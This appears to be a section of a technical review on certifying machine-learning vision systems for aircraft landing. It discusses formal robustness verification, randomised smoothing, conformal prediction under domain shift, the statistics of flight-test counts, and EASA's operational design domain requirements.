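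The visibility V appears in an exponent, which most verifiers can't process directly. Durand and colleagues solve a similar problem for camera motion, and their approach should work here too. They calculate a pixel's value at several parameter settings and fit straight lines to the results. They then shift the lines until they provably enclose the true curve, using a limit on how fast the curve can change.

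For a point 3 kilometres away, t rises from 0.166 at a visibility of 5 kilometres to 0.407 at 10. A straight line between those two values is at most about 0.015 below the true curve, so the curve lies between that line and a copy raised by 0.016. Splitting the range at 7.5 kilometres and drawing a line for each half reduces the largest gap to less than 0.004.

### Loose bounds and smaller ranges

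The simplest way to bound a network's output is to calculate the lowest and highest value that each quantity can take, layer by layer. These interval bounds are fast but can be very loose. Let b vary between −0.2 and 0.2 in the three-pixel example. The first pixel then lies between 0.4 and 0.8, the second between 0.2 and 0.6, and the third between 0.1 and 0.5. Combining the worst values gives a minimum score of

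2 × 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.3

although the true score is 0.5 throughout. The calculation has lost the fact that the pixels move together, so the verifier can't decide even though the developer described the change correctly.

One remedy is to split the range in half. For b between −0.2 and 0, the minimum becomes 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. For b between 0 and 0.2, it is 2 × 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Both are positive, which proves robustness over the whole range.

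Another remedy is to keep b as a symbol, so that 2b − b − b cancels before anyone inserts numbers. This is exact until the calculation reaches a ReLU whose input can have either sign, where the verifier has to approximate or split into cases.

Splitting the range is practical only with a few parameters. Dividing one parameter's range into ten parts creates ten problems, and doing the same for four parameters creates 10,000. Halving the range of every pixel in a 112-by-112 image would create 2 to the power of 12,544 problems.

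If only brightness varies, one could instead test the network at thousands of brightness values. A proof would also cover the values in between, but that may add little when the tests are so close together. With four parameters, testing every combination of a thousand values each would take a trillion tests. A proof would be far more valuable there, but also much harder to obtain.

### Boeing's runway points

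*Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, 2023) applied these methods to a prototype landing network from Boeing. The network finds 16 points on the runway: its four corners, four points on the threshold marking and eight on the touchdown markings. A solver then calculates the aircraft's pose from them, as in the landing systems described earlier. The network has 75 layers, about 2 million trainable parameters and about 1.6 million non-linear elements. Its inputs are greyscale images shrunk from 4,000 by 3,096 pixels to 112 by 112.

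The researchers extended a complete verifier called VENUS, which first computes fast, loose bounds to find the ReLUs that can't switch, then applies more precise methods to the rest. They picked 20 images at random and required each of the 16 points to stay in exactly the same pixel. The grey levels in the table assume that the network's pixel values of 0 to 1 correspond to 0 to 255 on the camera's scale.

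| Change | Largest size | In grey levels | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.00005 | 0.01 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.0005 | 0.13 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.05 | 13 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.0005 | – | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.005 | – | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.05 | – | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Independent pixel changes | 0.00000001 | 0.000003 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
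| Independent pixel changes | 0.001 | 0.26 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

(The paper defines contrast as multiplication by α but prints ranges centred on zero. Taken literally, these would turn the image almost black, so they are presumably deviations from 1, with 0.05 meaning a change of 5%.)

The brightness and independent-change results show the same effect as the three-pixel example, but at full scale. VENUS proved that 16 images tolerate a brightness change of 13 grey levels, but it couldn't prove that any image tolerates independent changes of a quarter of a level. The largest independent change it proved safe is about 1/400,000 of a grey level, so that proof has no practical value.

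A range of thirteen grey levels is useful for small variations in exposure, but the difference between noon and dusk is far larger. The two failures at 0.13 levels are odd, because nobody could see such a change. Two neighbouring pixels probably had almost equal scores for the same runway point, and the tiny change reversed their order. A move of one pixel matters because each pixel of the small image covers about 36 columns of the original.

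The researchers allowed three hours for each problem on a 12-core computer and did not publish individual running times. They also tried independent changes confined to small squares around the runway points, to imitate scenes where only some parts are hard to see. With changes of up to 0.01, the network was robust on all the images for squares of size 2 and on none for squares of size 64.

In 2026 Bougacha and colleagues cited this work as providing robustness guarantees for the perception stage of a landing system, which overstates a result based on 20 images. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024), by contrast, notes that the study covers only very slight changes and examines the network without the solver that follows. The solver uses all the points together, so whether a shift in one point matters depends on where the others are.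 *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) therefore verifies keypoint detectors against requirements that apply to the points jointly.

### Four parameters in a wildfire detector

The most relevant recent work on appearance, *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026), studies a different aircraft system, an infrared wildfire detector from the Israeli company Elbit Systems. One network proposes suspicious regions, and a second compares two successive images of each region and scores how likely it is to contain a new fire. The researchers add an artificial fire pattern, scaled by an intensity α, to the second image.

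The requirement is that a stronger fire never scores lower than the same fire at α = 1. This is weaker than requiring the score to rise steadily, because a score that started at 0.7, rose to 0.9 and then fell to 0.8 would still pass. Intensity is a single parameter and enters linearly, so the change fits into one extra layer. The verifiers solved each of these problems in under five minutes.

Blur was much harder. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, but the lens spreads its energy over 5 by 5 pixels, in a pattern that varies slightly between sensors. The requirement has four parameters: two for the fire's position within the pixel, one for blur width and one for intensity. The detector must report the fire for every combination within set ranges.

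The sensor's manufacturer supplies a formula for the blur, and laboratory measurements have confirmed that its error is negligible compared with the sensor's noise. But verifiers can't process this formula, so Refaeli and colleagues put another neural network that approximates it in front of the detector. Any proof then applies to the approximation, and someone still has to establish how far it can differ from the formula.

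### Proofs about landing geometry

Other landing studies model the camera's geometry rather than the light. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) wrote the equations of an ideal camera as a neural network with hand-set weights. This network turns the aircraft's position into an image of the runway's two edges, and a second network, the controller, turns that image into a steering command. Together they form a single network from position to command, which an ordinary verifier can analyse.

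The images have only 16 by 16 pixels, each black or white, and the controller has two layers of 128 neurons. Even so, the camera model needs 17,408 ReLUs for each runway edge. Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the possible positions into 4,096 regions and calculated how far the command could vary within a region before the aircraft might reach an unsafe state. A verifier then checked whether the controller stayed within that limit. This took 76 seconds per region on average, so all 4,096 would take about three and a half days. The safety calculation took between 2,000 and 7,000 seconds for each limit they tried and covered 20 steps, or 2 seconds of flight.

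The result covers the whole control loop, which the Boeing study doesn't. But the images contain only two perfect lines, so the result doesn't cover haze, glare or scenery. According to the paper, the method can't include image noise, and larger images make the problem much harder.

A year later, Santa Cruz and Shoukry allowed other objects in the image (*Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, 2023). Their event camera, which records changes in brightness, produced black-and-white images of 640 by 480 pixels. The runway was a model 20 centimetres wide and 30 centimetres long.

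The paper divides a small range of camera positions into 27 regions and calculates, for each region, every pixel that the runway could occupy. The system blanks out all the other pixels and checks whether what remains has the shape of a runway. The region that passes gives the approximate camera position, with a guaranteed limit on the error. Preparing all 27 regions took about nine hours on an Apple M1 Pro processor. In the two examples reported in detail, the error stayed below the limit.

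The guarantee assumes that nothing else in the scene looks like a runway and that no clutter touches the pixels near the real one. A parallel runway would violate the first assumption. The proof also models clutter as extra pixels added to a perfect image of the runway, so it does not cover a runway edge that fades in haze.

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) presents the latest version of their method, which tolerates a limited number of wrong pixels. Its guarantee holds for flat objects of known shape, such as runway markings and traffic signs, as long as the whole object is in view. The method still starts from a black-and-white image, so the effect of the weather depends on an earlier step that separates runway pixels from the rest. The user has to make sure that this step stays within the permitted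 error.

Durand and colleagues, from the air taxi company Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, also study geometry, but with ordinary images. They took a classifier trained on LARD that reports whether the runway is visible and checked whether small camera movements could change its answer. They could certify only 16% of the test images for movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. With the camera from the earlier examples, moving 10 centimetres sideways shifts a runway 3 kilometres away by about 0.03 pixels.

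The verifier can fail to certify an image that the classifier handles correctly, because the bounds on pixel values include some images that no camera position would produce. Even so, the figures aren't evidence that verification is close to handling large changes. Running time is also a problem. In the same study, verification took an average of 8 seconds for networks that read handwritten digits and 89 minutes for networks that recognise traffic signs, and the verifier couldn't certify any image for the traffic-sign networks.

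Unlike the detectors in earlier sections, none of these networks draws boxes around runways. Cohen's *Formal verification of high-dimensional Machine Learning (ML) based systems* describes adapting formal methods to runway detection as a significant challenge.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's weights. For brightness, the system makes many copies of an image, adds a random offset to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. If the offsets follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer has a probability p above one half, then that answer can't change for any brightness shift smaller than

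R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, R is 0.23, or about 59 grey levels.

This works for networks of any size, but the guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original network. The system must estimate p from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. With 1,000 copies per image and six images a second, the network would have to run 6,000 times a second.

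The formula assumes that two brightness shifts in a row equal one larger shift. This assumption fails once pixels reach pure white, because darkening the image afterwards doesn't restore the differences between them. Other changes need their own versions of the formula. According to Durand and colleagues, existing smoothing methods for camera motion require a three-dimensional scan of the scene.

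### Weather without a formula

The main objection to this work is that no formula captures real weather or a new camera. The haze equation assumes even haze, while real fog is patchy. Rain makes asphalt reflect the sky, snow covers the markings, and a low sun casts a hangar's shadow across the runway threshold. A new camera can change sharpening, noise and compression at once, and its manufacturer may not publish how it processes images.

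One approach is to learn the formula from data. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry describe research in which an image generator learns to turn a vehicle's state into a plausible camera image. The verifier then treats the generator and the controller as one network with only a few inputs. Some of those inputs could represent weather, so a developer could prove something about every image the generator can make, from light rain to heavy rain.

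Such a proof doesn't establish that the generator can make the images a real camera will record. Santa Cruz and Shoukry made this criticism in 2022, noting that researchers test such models only on samples. A generator trained without wet runways may never produce one. A generator may also shift the runway slightly, as style transfer can, and the proof would then treat the wrong runway position as correct.

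Almost every real image will differ slightly from anything even a very good generator can produce. With ten inputs, the generator can produce only a ten-dimensional family of images, while an image of 112 by 112 pixels has 12,544 dimensions, and sensor noise affects all of them. The developer could extend the proof to all images within a small distance of a generated one, but that would again allow pixels to change independently. In the Boeing study, changes of a quarter of a grey level were already too large. Networks trained for provable robustness might tolerate larger changes, but neither Boeing's network nor the LARD classifier was reported to have had such training.

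The other reply is to limit the proof to changes in brightness, contrast and lens blur. These have formulas, and a manufacturer can measure how much they vary between cameras, as with the wildfire sensor. A developer could prove that the network tolerates this variation and rely on tests, monitors and the ODD for the weather. This reply is more convincing because engineers can check its assumptions in a laboratory.

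It still leaves gaps within the photometric part. A proof about edited images may not carry over to real changes of exposure, just as Baek and colleagues found that training on edited images didn't. A shorter exposure also makes the noise stronger relative to the signal, and adding that noise to the formula would bring back the independent pixel changes that verifiers handle worst.

Finally, each of these photometric proofs covers changes to only one particular image. Boeing's network kept its answers on 16 of 20 images when brightness changed by up to 13 grey levels, but that doesn't prove anything about other images. To estimate how often the network would be robust on future approaches, a developer has to treat the images as a sample and make a statistical argument.

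## What do statistical guarantees mean after a shift?

A statistical guarantee uses a model's results on a sample of images to put an upper bound on how often the model will fail on new ones. It works for networks of any size and needs no formula for the weather, unlike the formal proofs described earlier. However, it assumes that the new images come from the same source as the sample, and a domain shift breaks that assumption.

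### Enlarging the runway box

A detector's box may cut off a runway corner that the later stages need. Conformal prediction is a method for adding a safety margin to a model's answers, and its most common version, split conformal prediction, works like this for runway boxes:

1. Set aside labelled calibration images that played no part in training.
2. Run the detector on them. For each image, measure the smallest margin in pixels that, added to every side of the box, would make it contain the whole runway.
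3. Choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the n margins from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. In use, enlarge every box by that margin.

The guarantee is then

P(enlarged box contains the runway) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration images and the new image are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives the short proof. If the images are exchangeable, the margin the new image needs is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 margins.

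The guarantee holds for any detector, though a bad one gets large margins. The training images don't have to resemble those the detector processes in use, so a developer could train it on daylight images, calibrate it on dusk images and have a valid guarantee for dusk.

Suppose 19 calibration images need margins of 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 14 pixels. For α = 0.1, the system uses the 18th margin in this list, because 20 × 0.9 = 18, and so adds 9 pixels to every side. A new image from the same source then has at least a 90% chance of needing a margin of 9 pixels or less.

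Suppose the aircraft flies into haze that doubles every error. A 9-pixel margin is then enough only for the 13 of the 19 images that needed 4.5 pixels or less in clear air, so coverage falls to about 68%. The system still adds 9 pixels, and the crew gets no sign that the guarantee no longer holds. Recalibrating on hazy images would restore 90% coverage with a margin of 18 pixels on each side, but a distant runway's 20-pixel box would then become 56 pixels wide and might include a parallel runway.

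Even without a shift, the 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 19 images, the true coverage of any one margin is typically 6 or 7 points away from 90%, and with 1,000 images about 1 point. Very low error rates also need large calibration sets. For α = 0.001, the set must have at least 999 images, because otherwise the required position lies beyond the end of the list. The method can't help with a runway the detector misses, since there is no box to enlarge.

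### Conformal boxes on LARD

Zouzou and colleagues applied this method to two small detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, fine-tuned on 11,546 artificial LARD images. They calculated a separate margin for each side of the box. With α = 0.3, they allowed each side an error rate of 7.5%, so that the combined error rate could not exceed 30%. One version of the margin adds a fixed number of pixels, and the other a fixed proportion of the box's width or height.

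They also introduced conformal average precision, which counts only "robust" detections, whose boxes pass the IoU threshold and contain the whole runway. They call it conformal mAP, for mean average precision, but the mean is taken over classes and runways are the only class here. Both scores in the table are out of 100.

| Detector | Ordinary AP | Conformal AP | Boxes containing the runway | Average margin per side |
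|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 96.9 | 0.8 | – | – |
| with fixed margins | 92.7 | 56.9 | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels |
| with proportional margins | 96.2 | 55.8 | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels |
| YOLOv6 | 98.1 | 1.3 | – | – |
| with fixed margins | 95.1 | 55.8 | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels |
| with proportional margins | 96.7 | 52.7 | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels |

The unmodified detectors score almost 100 on ordinary AP and almost zero on conformal AP because their boxes are in the right place but nearly all of them cut off a little of the runway. Enlarging the boxes by 11% to 16% in each direction fixes most of this. Ordinary AP falls slightly because some enlarged boxes drop below an IoU of 0.5. Fixed margins lower it more, probably because 9 pixels is large relative to a small, distant box.

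Conformal AP is lower than coverage because a box that cuts off part of the runway lowers both precision and recall, so the score is close to the square of the coverage (0.77² = 0.59). Coverage exceeded the 70% target in every case, which Zouzou and colleagues attribute to setting the four margins separately. If the sides failed independently, coverage would be 0.925⁴, or 73%, and it is higher when several sides fail in the same image.

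A 30% error rate is far too high for landing. About a quarter of the enlarged boxes still cut off part of the runway, and a lower α would require larger margins.

Zouzou and colleagues' calibration and evaluation images appear to come from the same LARD test set. They acknowledge that the guarantee relies on conditions in use matching those in calibration, but they did not test it when the two differ. The test set has about 28 artificial views of each runway. If they split it at random, nearly every runway was in both the calibration and evaluation images, so the measured coverage may not hold at a new airport.

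### What happened on the road at night

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026), a preliminary study, tests a mismatch. It calibrates the confidence threshold above which a detector reports an object, so that the detector would miss at most 20% of objects on average. Unlike box margins, this method covers objects the detector would otherwise fail to report.

With a threshold calibrated on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. In a second collection, with fog, rain, snow and sand, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog when it used a single threshold for all weather. Calibrating separately for each kind of weather reduced misses to about 19% in each.

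But separate thresholds produced many false alarms, between 1.6 and 6.2 per image in the bad-weather collection and between 43 and 117 at night. A landing system that reported 43 false runways per image would be useless, even though it met its guarantee. The system must also know which threshold to apply, and the team's camera-based weather estimators couldn't reliably detect fog.

One alternative is to use the margin or threshold for the worst known condition in all conditions. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested this on image classification. Coverage met the target in every test environment but was far higher than necessary. A runway detector using this approach would draw needlessly large boxes on clear days.

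A change in the mix of cases can also break the guarantee, even if no individual image looks different. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) resampled a medical test set to change how common each diagnosis was, and coverage fell below the target because some diagnoses had lower coverage than others.

### Reweighting the calibration images

If a developer knows how the mix will change, weighted conformal prediction can compensate. It gives each calibration image x the weight

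w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

where P describes the calibration images and Q the images in use. The system then takes the margin at which the total weight, instead of the number of images, reaches 1 − α. (The new image also gets a weight, which makes the margin slightly larger.)

Suppose a calibration set has 900 day images and 100 night images, and the chosen margin covers 95% of the day images and 45% of the night images. Overall coverage is 90%. If half of all approaches are at night, coverage falls to 70%. To correct for this, each day image should have a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each night image a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The resulting larger margin might cover 98% by day and 82% at night, which brings overall coverage back to 90%.

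The 100 night images now determine half of the result, so the margin is less certain. A common approximation for the effective number of images is

(Σw)² / Σw²

which here gives 360 instead of 1,000.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of new measurements from the same distribution, but only 82.2% after they shifted the inputs. Weighting restored coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated from unlabelled data.

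Those data had only five inputs per measurement. To estimate weights for images, a developer could train a classifier to distinguish calibration images from images in use, and set w = p/(1 − p), where p is the probability it gives to "in use". But if the classifier always gives probabilities of 0 or 1, every weight is zero or infinite. Networks nearly reached this point when identifying hospitals from their X-rays. It happened occasionally even with five inputs, so Tibshirani and colleagues had to limit p to between 0.01 and 0.99.

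Weighting the calibration images may be easier when a simple variable drives the change. If only the share of night approaches changes, the developer can get the weights from flight schedules without comparing pixels. This assumes that night images in use look like those in the calibration set, so it fails if the airline also changes the camera.

Weighting cannot make up for a condition that is absent from the calibration set. *KMM-CP* (2026) formally requires that any kind of image that can occur in use can also occur in calibration. Conditions that are merely rare in calibration can also weaken a guarantee. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), one small group becomes 21 times as common but still makes up only about 1% of the images in use. Under any bound that scales with the largest weight, the whole calibration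 set then counts as 21 times smaller.

### Adapting the margin over time

Adaptive conformal inference needs no knowledge of the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the working error rate αₜ after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the last answer fell outside its margin and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. With α = 0.1 and the paper's γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the working error rate by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next margin, and each success raises it by 0.05 points. In tests on stock market volatility, coverage stayed near 90% through the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed error rate failed badly for some stocks.

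The method needs feedback on whether each prediction was right before it makes the next one. A trader can measure the day's volatility when the day is over, but an aircraft that relies on a camera to locate the runway has no true position to check against during the approach. An airline could compare the recorded boxes with satellite positioning after routine flights and then update the margin, although the margin would still lag behind a sudden change in the weather.

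The guarantee also concerns only the long run. After T predictions, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

which is 181/T for the values above. An approach through the LARD 2.0 range takes about 82 seconds at 70 metres per second and produces about 490 images at six a second. Within a single approach, the formula therefore guarantees only that the miss rate is within 37 percentage points of the target. Getting within one point takes 18,100 images, or about 37 approaches. Over that time, misses at dusk can cancel out against needlessly wide margins at noon.

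*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives stronger results for short periods and drops several earlier assumptions, such as knowing the size of the shift in advance, but the method still needs the correct labels.

### A bound on error in a new domain

Learning theory offers a bound that doesn't depend on recalibration. It comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*:

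e_T ≤ e_S + ½d + λ

The model's error in the new domain, e_T, is at most e_S + ½d + λ, where e_S is its error in the original domain. The term ½d measures the distance between the domains. Any two models that the training method could produce will disagree at some rate in each domain, and ½d is the largest gap between these two rates over all such pairs. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, meaning the lowest combined error that any one of these models achieves across both domains.

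Suppose a network that reports whether a runway is visible is wrong on 2% of day images. If some pair of networks disagrees on 5% of day images and 65% of night images, and no pair has a wider gap, the distance term is 60%. With a best joint error of 3%, the bound on the network's night error is 2% + 60% + 3% = 65%, which is higher than the 50% error expected from tossing a coin.

For large networks the distance term is usually even higher. A flexible network can easily learn to tell day from night, so for any network, the family contains a second one that gives the same answer on bright images and the opposite answer on dark ones. The two agree on nearly all day images and disagree on nearly all night images, so the gap between their day and night disagreement rates is close to 100%. The family contains such pairs even if no developer would use the second network.

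Estimating the best joint error requires labelled images from the new domain, and a developer who has those can measure the model's error on them directly.

Experiments confirm that guaranteed error bounds are rarely usable after a shift. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, evaluated existing bounds on image classification tasks and found that all of them were vacuous, meaning too high to rule out any error rate. Combining them with a newer kind of analysis made them much tighter. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) called trustworthy and useful bounds for neural networks under shift an open problem, and its own bound depends on an unproved condition.

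The classical bound is more useful as a guide to training. According to *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* (2021), a developer can reduce error in the new domain by minimising the first two terms together, if the third is small. Feature alignment does roughly this. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) warns that bringing the domains closer may not be enough if no model does well in both.

### How many flawless approaches are enough?

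The most direct evidence is a count of approaches. If the true failure rate is p and the approaches are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a flawless test at the 95% level:

p ≈ 3/n

If 300 approaches are all flawless, they show that the failure rate is below about 1%, and 3,000 show that it is below 0.1%. Daedalean flew 18 approaches in Florida. Even if all of them had succeeded, the failure rate could still have been as high as 15%. A single failure in n approaches raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n. If the developer then retrains the network to fix the fault, the count of approaches should restart at zero.

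For large airliners, regulators generally expect failures that would destroy the aircraft to be rarer than one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. For the next most severe class of failure, the usual limit is one per ten million hours, which the same fleet could demonstrate in about three and a half years.

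These limits apply to the effects on the aircraft, so a vision model can fail more often if something else catches its errors. If the model fails once in 10,000 uses and an independent check misses one in 1,000 of those failures, an error gets past both once in 10 million uses. Testing can feasibly verify each rate. But fog or glare can affect the model and the check at the same time, so the developer would also have to show that their failures are independent.

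Simulators can produce millions of approaches cheaply, but the 3/n rule gives an upper bound only on the failure rate in the simulator, which may be far lower than the rate on real approaches.

### Thousands of images from ten approaches

Suppose a detector is correct on all 490 images from each of ten approaches, or 4,900 images in total. A developer who treats the images as independent would calculate an upper bound of 3/4,900, or 0.06%, on the error rate per image. But the images from one approach share the same runway, light and camera. If those conditions decide whether the detector works, the developer has effectively run ten trials, and the upper bound on the share of approaches that fail is 26%.

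The truth usually lies in between. If each approach has m images and any two of them have a correlation of ρ in their errors, the effective number of independent images is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, the 4,900 images provide about as much information as 98 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.5, about as much as 20. Because extra images from the same approach add almost no information, a developer with a fixed budget should fly more approaches in different conditions instead of recording each one at a higher frame rate.

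The right unit to count depends on the claim, and a claim about performance across airports needs a count of airports rather than images. Bougacha and colleagues' test set has tens of thousands of images from only about 130 airports. A detector that made no mistakes on these images could still fail at up to 2.3% of airports, at 95% confidence. That bound assumes the 130 airports are a random sample, but the dataset favours busy airports with good imagery.

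Conformal prediction has the same weakness. Taylor and colleagues point out that weather persists for minutes, so the next images a car records are not a random draw from a calibration set of mixed weather. An error margin that contains the true value 90% of the time on average may miss it for an entire approach in fog.

### A good average with a bad night

Imagine a test of 1,000 independent approaches, 980 by day and 20 at night, with a requirement to show a failure rate below 1%.

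| | Approaches | Failures | Failure rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 980 | 0 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Night | 20 | 4 | 20% | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% | 0.9% |

The system passes even though it failed on one in five night approaches. The overall figure is valid only for an airline with the same mix of day and night approaches as the test. An airline that flies half of its approaches at night should expect the system to fail on about 10% of all its approaches.

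Listing the results by condition reveals the problem, but might not have with fewer failures. If all 20 night approaches had succeeded, the upper bound for night would still be 14%. To show a failure rate below 1% in every condition, the developer needs about 300 approaches without a failure in each. Four times of day, five kinds of weather and three cameras make 60 combinations, which would require about 18,000 approaches.

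The developer can't avoid averaging by dividing the conditions ever more finely. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that a conformal method can't guarantee coverage for every individual input under every distribution unless its intervals are infinitely wide on average. A guarantee must therefore average over some group of images, and the developer has to choose the groups before knowing which condition will cause trouble. If the groups are day and night, a detector that fails only when a low sun shines along a wet runway can meet its target in both.

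## What do aviation authorities require, and what have they approved?

An applicant seeking approval for a runway detector must write down the conditions it is meant to work in and show with data that it works in them. European guidance describes these steps in some detail, but aviation does not yet have binding rules of its own for machine learning. No authority appears to have approved a safety-critical vision system that uses machine learning, although a traffic detector has been under review since December 2021.

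### Requirements traced to code

Aviation authorities usually approve software based on traceability. Engineers start with a requirement for the whole aircraft, divide it into requirements for each system and each program, and link every piece of code to the requirement it serves. A reviewer can then check that code exists for every requirement and that no code is there without a reason. The standards for this work are ARP4754 for systems, DO-178 for software and DO-254 for hardware.

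SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by two aviation standards bodies, points out that people can't directly understand a learned model's complex design or trace its details back to what the aircraft needs.

For the two-feature classifier from earlier, the requirement might be "report a runway when the image contains one". The program calculates c + ws, where c is the content, s the camera and w the weight on the camera. A reviewer can link each line of the program to the requirement, and tests can confirm that the computer does the sum correctly. But w comes from the training images, not the requirement, so the program would pass both checks with any value of w. If the correlation between camera and label reverses, its accuracy is 84% at w = 0 and 20% at w = 2.

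More detailed requirements help only up to a point. Dario and colleagues remark that developers often choose machine learning precisely because they can't specify the task completely. Similarly, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) writes in a paper for other authorities that the behaviour of a learned system "may be difficult to describe fully" through requirements passed down from system to component.

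EASA's remedy is learning assurance, which adds checks on the data and training. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) summarises learning assurance as all the actions needed to be confident enough that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The older standards still cover the rest of the system, including the program that runs the trained model on the aircraft's hardware.

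### Writing down the conditions

The applicant first describes who will use the system and for what, then the conditions in which the whole system will operate, which EASA calls the operational domain (OD). Last comes the operational design domain (ODD) of the learned component, which EASA defines as the conditions "under which a given AI/ML constituent is specifically designed to function as intended". (Carmakers use "ODD" for the conditions of the whole driving system.) The applicant should list the ODD's parameters and "trace them to the corresponding parameters pertaining to the OD when applicable".

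EASA doesn't say how to write such a list, so Werner and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, propose a table based on ISO 34503, a standard for automated driving. Each row names a condition, includes or excludes it, and gives its range. For the learned component, the researchers add a column for the expected distribution and another for the sensor that supplies the value. Part of the table for a runway detector might look like this, with invented values:

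| Condition | Status | Range | Expected distribution | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun elevation | Included | Above 5° | From the airline's timetable | Clock and position |
| Visibility | Included | At least 5 km | From weather records at the airports served | Airport weather report |
| Runway surface | Included | Dry or wet | From the same records | Airport weather report |
| Falling rain or snow | Excluded | Any | – | Airport weather report |
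| Exposure time | Included | Up to 5 milliseconds | From test flights | Camera |
| Dirt on the lens | Excluded | Any visible | – | None in flight |

Some of these conditions reach the detector only through the image, but Werner and colleagues say that these still belong in the ODD and the training data. No sensor measures dirt on the lens, so the applicant would have to rely on an inspection before take-off or on a monitor that examines the image.

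A table like this commits the applicant to every combination of the conditions it includes. This one includes low sun and wet runways, so the detector must also work when a low sun shines along a wet runway, unless the applicant adds a row that excludes that case.

Werner and colleagues tried their method on a collision avoidance system in which neural networks compress a large table of advice to pilots. The method produced a more detailed ODD than earlier attempts for the same use. The system takes in numbers such as distances rather than images, so the trial doesn't show how well an ODD written as a table can describe what a camera will see.

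### Turning conditions into image properties

Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, take that further step for LARD. The team came from Airbus, the French railway company SNCF and French research and defence organisations. They first defined a landing cone by six ranges: the distance to the runway, the vertical and lateral angles of the approach path, and the aircraft's yaw, pitch and roll. They then limited the ODD to runways with standard threshold stripes, approaches where the aircraft is in the cone of only one runway, and images that show the whole runway.

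This short list contains a conflict. Cappi and colleagues measure distance to the aiming point, which lies 300 metres beyond the threshold. Taken literally, this means that an aircraft at the near end of their cone, 0.08 nautical miles (about 150 metres) from that point, has already crossed the threshold, so a forward-facing camera can't show the whole runway. Bougacha and colleagues later tightened the cone, divided it into segments and ended it 280 metres before the threshold.

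Geometry can be translated exactly into image properties. Given the camera's focal length, an engineer can work out where the runway can appear by projecting its corners into the image from every position in the cone.

Weather is harder to translate. Cappi and colleagues suggest expressing it as ranges of contrast and brightness, each with a distribution that may differ between airports such as Toulouse and Montreal. They don't work out the ranges, but the haze equation shows that a contrast limit would have to change with distance. Suppose the ODD requires a visibility of at least 5 kilometres. At that limit, the white paint and asphalt in the earlier example differ by about 20 grey levels when seen from 3 kilometres away. The same difference seen from 1 kilometre away would mean a visibility of only 1.7 kilometres, which is well outside the ODD.

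An image's brightness is an unreliable measure of the light in the scene, because automatic exposure can make a picture taken at dusk as bright on average as one taken at noon, though the dusk picture will have more noise or motion blur. A requirement on light therefore needs to include the camera's settings, or images that meet it may look quite different from one another.

The source of the images can also restrict the ODD. Cappi and colleagues chose Google Earth Studio, which can't simulate bad weather or realistic night scenes, so they limited their ODD to clear daylight. Restricting the ODD is better than claiming conditions for which there are no data, but an applicant should state the reason openly. The team has since added Microsoft Flight Simulator to its tools, so the image source no longer requires this restriction.

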